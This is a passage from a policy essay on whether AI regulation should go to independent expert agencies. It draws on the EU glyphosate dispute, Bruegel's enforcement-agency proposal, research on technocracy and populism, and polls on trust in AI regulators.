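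Majone saw part of this problem in 1998, when he wrote that only elected politicians should resolve the conflict when an agency's decision has serious effects outside its own field, such as an environmental measure that eliminates jobs. He wanted overruling an agency to be neither too easy nor too difficult, and cited German merger control. A minister can allow a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has blocked, though ministers have rarely done so. The minister must first obtain the opinion of a second independent body, and everyone can see who is responsible.

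### Glyphosate

On Follesdal and Hix's continuum, the safety of a weedkiller should be one of the easier matters to leave to experts. Glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015, while the EU was considering whether to renew glyphosate's approval, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. National experts from all but one member state agreed with EFSA.

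The two agencies had examined different material. IARC used published research and included studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for. IARC's categories also describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. IARC puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate. These differences do not fully explain the disagreement, because EFSA also considered whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all and interpreted some of the same animal studies differently. That part of the disagreement was about evidence, and it continues. The European Chemicals Agency, which classifies hazardous substances, decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant a cancer classification. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms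 Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the agency has since reviewed a new study suggesting a danger even at supposedly safe doses, without changing its view.

The toxicology was unusually important because EU law forbids, with narrow exceptions, the approval of any pesticide that officials classify as a known or presumed human carcinogen. The legislature had made a value judgement in advance, as many people would like it to do for AI. But the rule also gave people who wanted glyphosate banned for other reasons, such as dislike of industrial farming or of Monsanto, a strong incentive to argue over whether it caused tumours in mice.

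**The citizens' initiative.** In 2017 more than a million people signed a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must answer but need not follow. It had three demands: a ban on glyphosate, pesticide approvals based only on published studies commissioned by public authorities, and mandatory targets for reducing pesticide use. The Commission refused the ban, citing the scientific assessments, and promised a new law on the studies. It at first declined to propose targets, then proposed them in 2022, but the European Parliament voted the plan down.

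The EU had left the decision about acceptable risk to politicians, but several of the most important ones declined to make it when glyphosate's approval came up for renewal. Renewal normally takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. In 2016 governments could not agree, and the Commission extended the approval by eighteen months. In November 2017 they renewed it for five years, by 18 votes to 9 with one abstention. That vote succeeded only because Germany's agriculture minister voted in favour against the wishes of the environment minister. In 2023 France and Germany abstained and there was no qualified majority for or against, so the Commission renewed the approval for ten years on its own authority.

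By 2023, the hardest questions about glyphosate concerned wildlife and biodiversity rather than cancer. EFSA's assessment that year found no critical area of concern, but it did find a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses. It could not reach a firm conclusion on biodiversity, partly because nobody had agreed on specific goals for what to protect, and more experiments could not supply those goals.

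| Dispute | Could more research settle it? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Does glyphosate cause cancer? | Largely | The Commission, relying on the EU's scientific agencies |
| May assessors use unpublished company studies? | No, though publication lets others check them | The EU legislature, in 2019 |
| How much harm to wildlife is acceptable? | No | The Commission, after governments failed to agree |
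| Should farmers use fewer pesticides overall? | No | The European Parliament, which rejected targets in 2023 |

The 2019 transparency law addressed the complaint about secret studies. Companies must now notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application, so they cannot quietly drop one with unwelcome results. EFSA publishes the studies early, and the Commission can ask it to order more studies to check disputed findings. Industry still pays for most of the research, a practice the petitioners had wanted to end. The law took effect in 2021, after the manufacturers had filed their second application for glyphosate, so the glyphosate case provides little evidence of how well the law works.

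Environmental groups continue to contest the evidence. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, accused both EU agencies of failing to report glyphosate's toxicity correctly, according to Agence Europe's *Coalition of NGOs takes legal action against European Commission’s decision*. A French group challenging the 2023 renewal in court was still waiting for a ruling at the end of October 2026 (Agir pour l'Environnement, *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?*, 2026).

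Politicians cannot simply ignore the scientists either. In 2021 the Commission and member states renewed the approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide highly toxic to bees, although EFSA had identified critical areas of concern. A lower court upheld the decision in 2024, reasoning that the Commission, as risk manager, could impose measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level (Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses PAN Europe’s action*). The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in December 2025 and found the renewal unlawful, according to PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*. But governments can still change the law, so how often scientists must reassess a product is also a political decision. In September 2026 governments backed longer approval periods for pesticides, which PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening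 of pesticide safety* (2026) calls a serious rollback of safeguards.

### How much help to an attacker is too much?

One of the main questions for an AI regulator is how much a model helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon, compared with what they could do without it. Researchers call this difference uplift. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose researchers ask 200 volunteers with basic training in biology to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Half can use an AI model, and half can use only an internet search. Fifteen succeed with the model and five without it, an uplift of 10 percentage points. With so few volunteers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points, and a larger trial would narrow the range. An expert agency can measure uplift in this way, and politicians have nothing useful to add.

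The danger also depends on how many people would seriously try and how often success at this step would lead to an attack, neither of which the trial measures. If intelligence analysts put these at 20 people a year and 1 in 100, the model adds 20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years. Experts are probably still the best people to make these estimates, but nobody can check them as they would a laboratory result.

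Whether one extra attack in fifty years is too many, given what the model might do for medicine, is a political question. Suppose a legislature answers it by setting a limit of one extra attack per century. The best estimate exceeds that limit, but at the low end of the range, with an uplift of 2 points, the model would add only one attack every 250 years. The agency still has to decide whether to block the model on the best estimate or wait until it is nearly certain that the model exceeds the limit. This choice of statistical threshold determines whether a mistake would hurt the developer or the public. Designing the trial involves similar choices, such as whether to test trained biologists, who might get more out of the model than novices would, and whether to remove the model's safeguards first.

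A statute could settle some of these choices by stating who gets the benefit of the doubt and what kind of attacker the tests should assume. It could not foresee them all, so the agency would have to explain the rest in public. If a ban followed automatically from a test result, both the developer and people who opposed the model for other reasons would fight over the test, as happened with glyphosate. The EU's register of pesticide studies would be worth copying because it would stop a developer from running five trials and submitting only the most reassuring one. Full publication of the studies would be harder to copy, since details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker.

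### The AI Office and Bruegel's proposal

The EU has not given these tasks to separate institutions for AI. The AI Office belongs to the Commission department for digital policy, which also drafts AI legislation and promotes Europe's AI industry. Decisions to restrict a model or fine its developer rest with the commissioners, who are politicians nominated by national governments and approved by the European Parliament. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model but cannot require the Office to act.

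*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, published in March 2026 by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, examines whether an independent agency should take over enforcement of the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act on competition and the Digital Services Act on online platforms. It describes pressure on the Commission from two directions. The United States has demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs, and the Commission has given way to trade threats before, as when it suspended work on a digital tax in 2021. Within Europe, protectionists might want the Commission to punish American companies to help European ones. Bruegel found no evidence yet that the Commission had enforced the laws wrongly, but acknowledged that this would be difficult to prove, because it is hard to show that the Commission should have opened a case it never opened.

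Bruegel uses a simple game to show how independence could help the EU resist foreign threats. Suppose that the EU gains 3 and the United States loses 1 when a rule is enforced, and that in a trade war the EU loses 5 and the United States loses 2. If the Commission believes that the United States will retaliate, it expects a net loss of 2 (3 − 5) from enforcing the rule, so it gives way. If an independent agency enforces the rule and the Commission cannot stop it, the United States would lose 2 by retaliating and the rule would still be enforced, so Bruegel expects the threats to stop working.

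This may be too optimistic. The Americans could instead threaten the EU's legislators, who can change the law. They might also retaliate even when it hurts them, in which case the EU would lose 2 each time because nobody could back down. Bruegel itself cites American tariffs in 2025 that hurt American manufacturers.

Nevertheless, Bruegel recommends an agency only for the Digital Services Act. It sees no strong case yet for moving the AI Act to one, because the law is still changing quickly and the Commission would lose the expertise it needs to draft amendments. Any new agency would also take three or four years to set up, and studies of competition authorities have found that formal independence has no effect if governments keep some control in practice.

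Bruegel thinks the *Meroni* doctrine would be less of an obstacle for AI because the AI Act mostly regulates products and leaves the enforcer little discretion. This is doubtful for frontier models. Bruegel classes testing, auditing and investigating as technical, but a frontier AI regulator's most important judgement is whether a developer has done enough to reduce large-scale risks, and Bruegel says this may involve some subjectivity.

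Bruegel's recommendation is also in tension with Majone's argument. The Digital Services Act covers harmful content online and so involves disputes about free speech, which are among the least technical in EU regulation. Bruegel wants to insulate the Act first because it faces the most political pressure, whereas Majone would leave serious conflicts of value to elected politicians. Bruegel answers that the Commission would keep the final say on broad principles while the agency set technical measures and decided individual cases. The glyphosate dispute suggests that the Commission and national governments would have to use that final say even when doing so was unpopular, or the agency's experts would settle the principles case by case.

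The AI Act requires the Commission to assess in 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act, a change that would take some power away from the Commission itself.

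## Whether delegation increases support for populist parties

The glyphosate dispute led to a petition and several lawsuits, but no party rose to power by campaigning against EFSA. Critics of insulated agencies such as Mair and Mudde expected a more serious effect, with populist parties gaining votes when governments hand decisions to bodies that voters cannot remove. If they are right, an insulated AI regulator could help populist politicians win office and then abolish it.

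The prediction holds only if populist parties win more votes than they would have won had elected politicians made the same decisions in the same economic conditions. Popul gains after governments delegate are not enough to show this, because governments often delegate during a crisis, and the crisis itself may help populists. Causation could also run the other way, since a government losing voters to populists may bring in experts to share the blame. Good evidence would compare places that suffered equally but delegated to different degrees, and would show that the populist vote rose after delegation rather than before it.

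*How nonmajoritarian institutions make silent majorities vocal* makes the claim most directly, arguing that central banks, constitutional courts and international organisations have locked in liberal policies in most established democracies, and that this helps to explain the rise of authoritarian populism. The Loop's *How to understand the rise of authoritarian populism* adds that ordinary people have come to see such institutions as biased towards open borders and free markets. The evidence is mainly that governments delegated power and populists later attacked the bodies that had gained it. But trade and immigration also grew in those decades, so this sequence alone cannot show that delegation caused the rise of populism.

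### The eurozone comparison

*Global crises and populism* (Guiso, Herrera and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the comparison needed to test the claim. A country in the eurozone cannot devalue its currency, and the European Central Bank (ECB) sets one interest rate for all members. EU rules also limit a government's deficit to 3 per cent of national income and its debt to 60 per cent. A eurozone government therefore has fewer ways to respond to factory closures than a government with its own currency. The paper calls this a policy straitjacket and predicts that frustrated voters will turn to parties that promise an easy way out.

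The four economists collected results from national elections between 2000 and 2015, broken down into areas about the size of an Italian province. They identified populist parties from a list that the political scientist Stijn van Kessel had drawn up from manifestos and speeches and checked with experts on each country. Then they measured how badly two economic shocks had hit each area.

**Chinese imports.** The first measure combined the growth of Chinese imports in each industry with the share of local workers that industry employed in 2000. European demand can also affect imports, so the economists used the growth of American imports from China to isolate the part that came from China's increasing competitiveness. They compared areas within the same country at the same election, which removes the effect of anything common to the whole country, such as an unpopular prime minister.

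In the eurozone, populists did better where Chinese competition was stronger. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to it raised their vote share by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average share of 6.3 per cent. The difference between the least and most exposed areas was about 10.5 points. In eastern countries outside the euro, more exposed areas voted less for populists. Guiso and colleagues attribute this partly to western companies moving production east to cut costs, which shifted jobs from places like Italy to places like Romania.

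That movement of factories makes eastern Europe a poor comparison for judging the effect of the eurozone's constraints on policy, so the economists added Sweden, a western economy with similar industries and its own currency. A one-unit increase in exposure, a little over three standard deviations, raised the populist vote by about 4.7 points in the eurozone, about 3.5 points more than in Sweden. The economists attribute the difference to the constraints on policy, which would then explain 74 per cent of the eurozone effect.

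The 74 per cent is a rough estimate. It assumes that Swedish companies had as much reason to move east as Italian ones, and the data include only 63 local results from Sweden. With Britain added, the coefficients implied that Chinese competition slightly reduced populist voting in western areas outside the euro, which would put the share due to constraints above 100 per cent. The effect was larger inside the eurozone in every version, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

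Companies that depend on loans and outside investors suffer most when banks stop lending. The economists estimated each area's vulnerability by combining local employment in each industry with a measure of this dependence that Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales published in 1998 for American manufacturing industries. In an area of average vulnerability, the financial crisis raised the populist vote by about 1.7 points outside the euro and 4.9 points inside it. Inside the eurozone, the effect was about 5.5 points in the countries with the tightest constraints on borrowing and interest rates, and 1.3 points in the others.

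### Constraint, hardship and expert agencies

These results are good evidence that economic hardship helps populists more when a national government cannot respond to it. They are much weaker evidence about expert agencies. Sweden and Britain also have independent central banks, so countries on both sides of the comparison delegated interest rates to experts. But Sweden's central bank sets rates to suit Sweden, while the ECB has to find one rate for Germany and Greece. The limits on deficits and debt are rules that elected governments agreed on by treaty, not decisions by an expert agency.

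The method could not detect a general reaction against delegation because it compared Italian provinces with one another. If resentment of the ECB had made Italians everywhere 5 points more likely to vote for populists, the comparison would not have shown it. It could detect only the extra reaction in the provinces that suffered most.

Changes in public trust are also more consistent with frustration with Europe than with dislike of experts. By 2014, trust in the ECB was almost 30 per cent below its 2000 level in the eurozone, while in countries outside the euro it was about 30 per cent above. But eurozone citizens' trust in the European Parliament, whose members they elect, had fallen by almost as much.

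In a discussion of the paper when the journal published it, the economist Ghazala Azmat pointed out that the most constrained countries were also the weakest economies, so the estimate may combine the effects of weakness and constraint. Guiso and colleagues reply that comparing areas within a country removes national differences in how severe the crisis was. This addresses only part of the objection, because people who lose their jobs in a weak economy may also get less help and be less likely to find new work, whatever currency the country uses.

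The crisis results also leave out the eurozone's two largest countries, because the data contain no French election after 2002 and no German one after 2005. They do include Spain, where the common interest rate fitted worse than anywhere except Greece and unemployment had passed 20 per cent by 2011, but van Kessel's list contained no Spanish party. Activists founded Podemos, a left-wing populist party, only in 2014, and it won about a fifth of the vote with its allies the next year. Frustration may therefore not affect an election until a suitable party exists. Britain also complicates the argument, because it voted to leave the EU in 2016 despite having its own currency and central bank. A count of votes for populist parties does not capture that protest.

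Guiso and colleagues would give Europe a common budget that could help struggling countries, because they think European institutions received enough power to constrain national governments but not enough to act in their place. They do not recommend taking powers back from those institutions.

Morelli, one of the four economists, later argued that the ECB had limited populism. Its large-scale purchases of government bonds reduced the interest governments paid on their debts and left them more to spend on welfare. He calls this the "ECB levee" and believes that without it the populist wave might have endangered Europe. He does not estimate how much the purchases reduced the populist vote, so his argument is plausible but not established. If he is right, an insulated body reduced discontent by doing what the rules prevented elected governments from doing.

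But the purchases had opponents. Many German savers blamed the ECB for the low interest they earned, and in 2016 the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, said its policy was responsible for half of the recent success of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party. Like Morelli, he had no estimate to support his claim. The two claims are compatible, because the same decision can relieve Italian taxpayers and anger German savers.

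### The Monti government and after

Technocratic governments offer a different test of whether rule by experts repels voters, because the experts run the whole country and not just one agency. If it does, the effect should have appeared under Mario Monti's government in Italy. In November 2011 investors were demanding more than 7 per cent interest to lend to Italy, and Silvio Berlusconi resigned as prime minister. The president replaced him with Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, who formed a cabinet without party politicians. Parliament approved it, and Monti soon raised the pension age and taxed people's main homes.

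Merler (2019), in *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy*, treated Monti's appointment as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare otherwise similar people. Merler expected that the appointment could lower satisfaction with democracy, because citizens had less influence over who governed them, or raise it, because the new government might work better. According to Vittori, Paulis and colleagues (2022), in *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?*, Merler found that the appointment coincided with greater satisfaction with democracy and more positive expectations for the economy. Merler concludes more cautiously that attitudes to technocracy are more complex than people often assume.

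In another poll soon after the appointment, 79 per cent of Italians approved of the new government and nearly 84 per cent approved of Monti himself, as stol.it's *Italiens neue Regierung erhält in Umfrage Rekordzustimmung von 79 Prozent* reported. Some of this was probably relief at Berlusconi's departure, since Gallup's *Two Thirds Italians Disapprove Leadership* found that 61 per cent had disapproved of him before he left. Monti's arrival removed an unpopular leader as well as elected ministers, so comparing opinion before and after cannot separate the effects of the two.

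Enthusiasm for the Monti government had faded by spring 2012, but then it partly recovered. *Il giudizio sul governo Monti e la soddisfazione per la democrazia* (De Lucia, 2012) reports interviews with the same 1,524 people in April and November 2012. Approval of the government rose from 41 to 48 per cent, while the share not at all satisfied with how Italian democracy worked rose from 37 to 43 per cent. If resentment of rule by experts had caused this dissatisfaction, approval of the government should have fallen, so it is more likely that many Italians had lost patience with the parties. Hardship also mattered. In November only 31 per cent of the unemployed approved of the government, compared with 54 per cent of office workers in private companies.

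The election of February 2013 looks like a much clearer rejection. The Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo co-founded in 2009, won about 26 per cent in its first general election, while Monti's coalition won less than 11 per cent. Five Star attacked the whole political class, and all the largest parties had voted for Monti's measures, so it was one of the few parties angry voters could choose. This is close to what Mair predicted.

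But Italy was also in a deep recession, and several parties had been caught misusing public money. The Northern League, an older populist party, lost about half its share of the vote after a financial scandal of its own, even though it had opposed Monti from the start.

Monti looks less important over a longer run of elections. The table shows the combined vote for Five Star, the League and Brothers of Italy, a right-wing party founded in 2012. It gives totals with and without Berlusconi's party, which van Kessel counts as populist and many Italians regard as an ordinary conservative party.

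| Elections | Who governed in between | Populist vote with Berlusconi's party | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2013 | Berlusconi, then Monti | 46% to 53% | 8% to 32% |
| 2013 to 2018 | Three prime ministers from the centre-left Democratic Party | 53% to 68% | 32% to 54% |
| 2018 to 2022 | Giuseppe Conte, then Mario Draghi | 68% to 58% | 54% to 50% |

By either count, populists gained about as much or more under the elected politicians who followed Monti as in the period that included his government. They lost ground in the period that ended with Draghi, a former president of the ECB, who became prime minister in February 2021. Brothers of Italy, the main party that stayed out of his coalition, rose from 4 to 26 per cent, so being the obvious opposition to a technocrat clearly helped. But most of its new votes seem to have come from other populist parties. Draghi also had a recovering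 economy and European money to spend, while Monti had to raise taxes in a recession. Three periods in one country cannot prove much, but economic hardship seems to explain the changes in populist support better than technocratic government does.

Greece also had a technocratic prime minister while Monti was in office. Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, took office in November 2011 and left after the election of May 2012, in which the left-wing populist party Syriza increased its share of the vote from 5 to 17 per cent. But Papademos had governed for only six months, party politicians had begun the spending cuts in 2010, and unemployment had more than doubled since 2009. It is therefore hard to attribute much of Syriza's rise to his being a technocrat.

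### Tests of technocracy itself

*The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation* (Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta, 2025) covers 371 general elections in twenty western European countries since the Second World War. It compares turnout with the share of ministries that technocrats held just before each election. A fully technocratic cabinet was associated with turnout about 3.4 percentage points lower than a cabinet of party politicians, after allowing for the economy, corruption, the voting system and several other influences. Also allowing for lasting differences between countries lowers the estimate to 2.7 points.

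This supports part of Mair's argument, since people have less reason to vote if they think elections do not determine who governs. But people who stay at home add no votes for populists, and the populist share would rise only slightly even if all of them were supporters of other parties. Suppose that 80 of every 100 citizens vote and 20 of those 80 choose populists, which gives populists 25 per cent. If 3.4 supporters of other parties stop voting, the populist share rises to 20 out of 76.6, or about 26 per cent. Parties may also appoint technocrats when voters are already losing interest, in which case the appointments would partly result from that loss of interest.

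An experiment by Vittori and colleagues is evidence against backlash. While Mario Draghi was prime minister, they showed 5,000 Italians policies that his cabinet was discussing and varied whether a technocratic minister or a party leader proposed them. People were more willing to accept a policy when a technocrat proposed it, especially on economic questions. The difference was largest among people whose political views would normally lead them to reject the policy, and it disappeared among those who already agreed with it.

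On this evidence, people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when it is attributed to an expert. But the respondents were reacting to a proposal in a survey. They had not paid the tax or lost the benefit, and they did not have to decide how to vote two years later.

Populists often appoint technocrats themselves, which is the strongest reason to doubt a simple story in which technocrats drive voters to populism. Pilet, Puleo and Vittori (2023), in *Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe*, examined more than 7,000 ministers in thirty European countries from 2000 to 2022, including about 900 technocrats. They found that the larger the share of populist parties in a cabinet, the more likely it was to contain technocrats. No other factor they tested had as large an effect. Perceived corruption had a small effect, and they detected none from economic conditions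 or changes in party support. Even in Sweden, which Guiso and colleagues used as their example of a country without the straitjacket, about a fifth of ministers were technocrats.

In Italy in 2018, Five Star and the League, the two parties that had campaigned hardest against the establishment, chose Conte, a law professor who had never held elected office, as prime minister. They gave the finance ministry to an economics professor and the foreign ministry to a man who had served in Monti's cabinet. New parties may appoint experts because they lack experienced people of their own or need to reassure investors. In 2021 Five Star's members voted to support Draghi's government.

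Some populists go further and make expertise part of their appeal. The Czech billionaire Andrej Babiš promised to run the state like a company, and his party, ANO, appears on van Kessel's list. Such politicians accuse the old parties of incompetence as well as corruption. They can attack an elite in the name of the people and still want capable managers in charge. American Affairs calls this combination "technopopulism" and describes a feedback loop in which dissatisfaction with politicians produces technopopulist governments, which distance politics further from society and increase the dissatisfaction. That is possible, but if distrust of parties causes both populism and technocracy, they will often appear together even if neither produces the other.

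Populism may also increase support for technocracy. Zenklusen proposes in *The Technocratic Counter-Reaction* that some mainstream voters come to favour government by experts because they dislike populists. Spain is one of the test cases because the right-wing party Vox rose there from almost nothing to 15 per cent of the vote between 2018 and 2019. If the hypothesis is correct, a country could become more populist and more technocratic over the same period, with the rise in populism coming first.

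A more direct test would follow many countries that made the same kind of agency independent at different times. It would compare the later change in populist parties' vote share with the change in countries that had similar economic conditions but kept the same decisions under a minister. Neither Guiso and colleagues nor the studies of technocratic cabinets do this. Those cabinets are also a poor proxy for an agency. They control taxes, pensions and the rest of government policy, and voters know who is in them, while most voters never think about who regulates medicines or banks.

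### Visible losses and an AI agency

An AI agency that required a handful of developers to test their models, report incidents and hire auditors would do most voters no visible harm. The European evidence gives little reason to expect such an agency to help populists, even if its members were very hard to remove. In the eurozone, constraints on national policy mattered for populist support where factories were closing, but seem to have mattered little where local industry was doing well. The agency could still lose its independence in other ways, as the FTC did.

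Withdrawing a model that many small businesses already depended on would be riskier, as the FDA found with saccharin. The eurozone results suggest that governments should then be able to help the people affected. A legislature could, for example, fund emergency help while businesses switch to another model, or let a minister publicly overrule the agency under strict conditions, as German law allows for mergers. Voters could then ask politicians for something other than the agency's abolition.

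Models that an agency approves could cause the job losses most like those from Chinese imports. If AI replaced many of the workers in a few towns, a safety agency would not have caused the losses, but a minister might use its approval as an easy excuse for inaction, saying that independent experts had cleared the model and nothing more could be done. Those workers would then be in much the same position as workers in a eurozone factory town whose government blamed rules it could not change.

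Politicians can avoid this by limiting the agency's remit to specific dangers and remaining responsible for taxes, benefits and employment law. They would also need money, but Morelli warns that revenue may fall just as more people need help, because automation reduces the share of national income that goes to wages, which governments tax heavily. He expected politicians to blame immigrants and foreign competition anyway, because voters would find a ban on new technology hard to accept. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence suggests that voters may no longer find such a ban hard to accept.

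An international agreement that set limits on AI would resemble the euro more than any national agency does, because no parliament could change it alone. The risk of populist backlash would be modest if the agreement covered only a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It would be much greater if the agreement also restricted how governments could protect workers or support their own industries, because a country hit harder than the others would need permission from all of them to respond.

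## Whether voters reject experts, and what AI's opponents demand

The studies of the euro crisis counted votes for populist parties, which are only an indirect sign of what people think of experts. Surveys about who should decide are a more direct measure, and in them experts are popular, even among people with populist views. In American polls on AI, respondents agree much more on strict rules than on who should enforce them.

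### Support for rule by experts

In 2016 Michael Gove, a British minister campaigning for Brexit, said that "people in this country have had enough of experts". In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) examined how common the opposite view is in nine European democracies. Their survey measured anti-politics (roughly, a low opinion of parties and politicians), elitism (the belief that a capable few should lead) and expertise (the belief that skilled and knowledgeable people decide better than politicians do). They then used latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, to identify citizens with technocratic, populist and party-democratic views.

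About 12 per cent of citizens had technocratic views, rising to between 13 and 20 per cent in southern and eastern Europe. These people were better educated than populists, more interested in politics and more trusting of political institutions. The two groups disagreed about elitism, but both disliked politics as usual. Surprisingly, populist citizens also strongly wanted more expertise in politics. A populist voter might therefore be happy for scientists to test AI models, but resent a board whose members seem to think that ordinary people have no business questioning them.

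Support for experts is much higher when surveys ask simpler questions. The European Values Survey asks whether it would be good to have experts, not the government, make decisions. LSE (2016) reported that 83 per cent of Poles, 84 per cent of Romanians and over half of Americans viewed this favourably. In Cyprus, support had risen from less than 30 per cent in 2008 to about 54 per cent. But the same article cautioned that respondents may have different things in mind when a survey mentions unelected experts. A respondent who is thinking of a good doctor, for example, has not endorsed a central bank. The question also does not mention anything the experts might decide, which makes it easy to prefer them to politicians.

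In *Parliament, people or technocrats*, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2021) proposed that people choose a decision-maker partly by guessing what it would decide. Survey experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom supported the theory. Suppose AI rules can range from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (a complete ban), and current policy is 2. A woman who wants an 8 thinks experts favour 7 and the average citizen favours 5. She prefers experts, because they would bring policy within 1 point of what she wants, while a referendum would bring it within 3 and parliament might leave it 6 points away. If she learns that experts actually favour 3, she should prefer the referendum, because experts would leave policy 5 points from what she wants.

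This need not conflict with the Italian experiment by Vittori and colleagues, in which an expert's name made people more willing to accept policies they would normally oppose, because the two studies asked about different things. People may be more open to an expert's proposal and still not want to hand the decision to experts permanently. For an AI agency, this means much of its early support could come from people who expect it to be strict, and they might withdraw it once the agency started approving models.

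### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report the largest recent study of how people want governments to regulate AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

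People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred having government rather than firms in charge, but this effect was only about a quarter as large. This preference appeared in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in India or South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and firms. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about safety and more about having government in charge. If that holds for AI politics generally, the people most likely to join a revolt against elites will judge a regulator mainly by how well it protects them.

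"Government authorities" could mean a minister or an independent board, so the study provides no evidence on insulation. American polls have a similar gap, but they separate support for rules from trust in whoever applies them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, about a week after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports 2,036 interviews from late summer 2025.

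| Subject of the question | Answers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Making companies publish safety-test results | 89% support | Verasight |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% support | Verasight |
| Federal power to block a risky system | 80% support | Verasight |
| Final say when government and companies disagree on safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% | Verasight |
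| Whom to trust on whether Anthropic's model is safe | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, no opinion 56% | Verasight |
| Trust to govern AI | Independent experts 56%, technology companies 50%, federal government 35% | Fathom |

Four in five Americans would let the federal government block a risky model. But in a real dispute over a particular model, fewer than one in three trusted the government's judgement more than the company's. Most had no opinion, which is reasonable when neither side has published its evidence. People can consistently support a power while doubting the officials who use it, just as someone may want the police to be able to make arrests but doubt the local police chief.

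Independent experts came first in Fathom's survey, with similar support in both parties. Fathom campaigns for new forms of AI oversight, so it has an interest in that result. The finding that half of Americans trust technology companies also looks fragile. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 82 per cent of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. People may think of a useful product when asked about "companies" and of a billionaire when asked about "executives". In the same poll, 56 per cent of voters favoured a federal AI agency and 14 per cent opposed one, so the basic idea was popular before most of the current disputes began.

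Trust in the government as a regulator also varies with party. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, the Pew Research Center found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the earlier pattern. The most likely reason is the change of President. An agency that did not answer to the President might keep both parties' trust for longer, though supporters of insulation rarely make this argument. But people would have to know about the agency's independence and believe in it, and the Federal Reserve, which is more independent than almost any other American agency, is not especially popular.

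Researchers could test whether voters care about insulation by running a study like Lundgren and Tallberg's that also varies whether politicians can dismiss the regulator's head. Until someone does, the finding that 56 per cent trust independent experts is weak evidence of public support for an independent agency, because many of those respondents may be picturing university scientists rather than officials who can ban a product.

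### Data centres, jobs and company leaders

The American backlash against AI began with data centres. In August 2025, people concerned about water marched through San Marcos, Texas, against proposed data centres. Lissner's *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (2026) uses the protest as an illustration. Residents elsewhere crowded town halls with similar complaints. By May 2026, the New York Times columnist David Wallace-Wells saw the anger spreading from data centres and job losses to the AI companies, which he said many people now regarded as "the new faces of American oligarchy". New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026) quotes his column.

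Data centres are a convenient target because a county can refuse a building permit, while few voters can influence how a company trains a model. Brookings therefore sees the local protests as part of a larger struggle over whether democratic institutions or private companies will control AI. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders accept that residents have good reasons to object, but fear that arguments about land will distract people from the companies' political and financial power. Moving a data centre to another county would satisfy the neighbours but would not reduce that power.

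More people worry about AI's effect on jobs than about any data centre. Fathom found that 49 per cent of Americans expected AI to cause significant job losses, up from 44 per cent a year earlier, while the share who expected it to create new opportunities fell from 43 to 37 per cent. More than 70 per cent wanted the government to protect threatened jobs and support people who lose theirs. YouGov (2026) found in February that most Americans expected fewer jobs and thought companies were investing too much in AI.

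Opponents of AI companies disagree about whether the technology could kill everyone. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), Merchant rejects the idea but thinks it may help the movement against big technology companies. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Leigh Phillips notes that many on the left dismiss such warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that helps the companies by exaggerating how powerful their products are. Phillips thinks the dangers are real and wants unions and state regulation to confront them together. An agency that tested models only for catastrophic risks would at least partly answer Phillips's concern, but people who share Merchant's view might see it as a distraction from what the companies are already doing.

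### The Pro-Human Assembly

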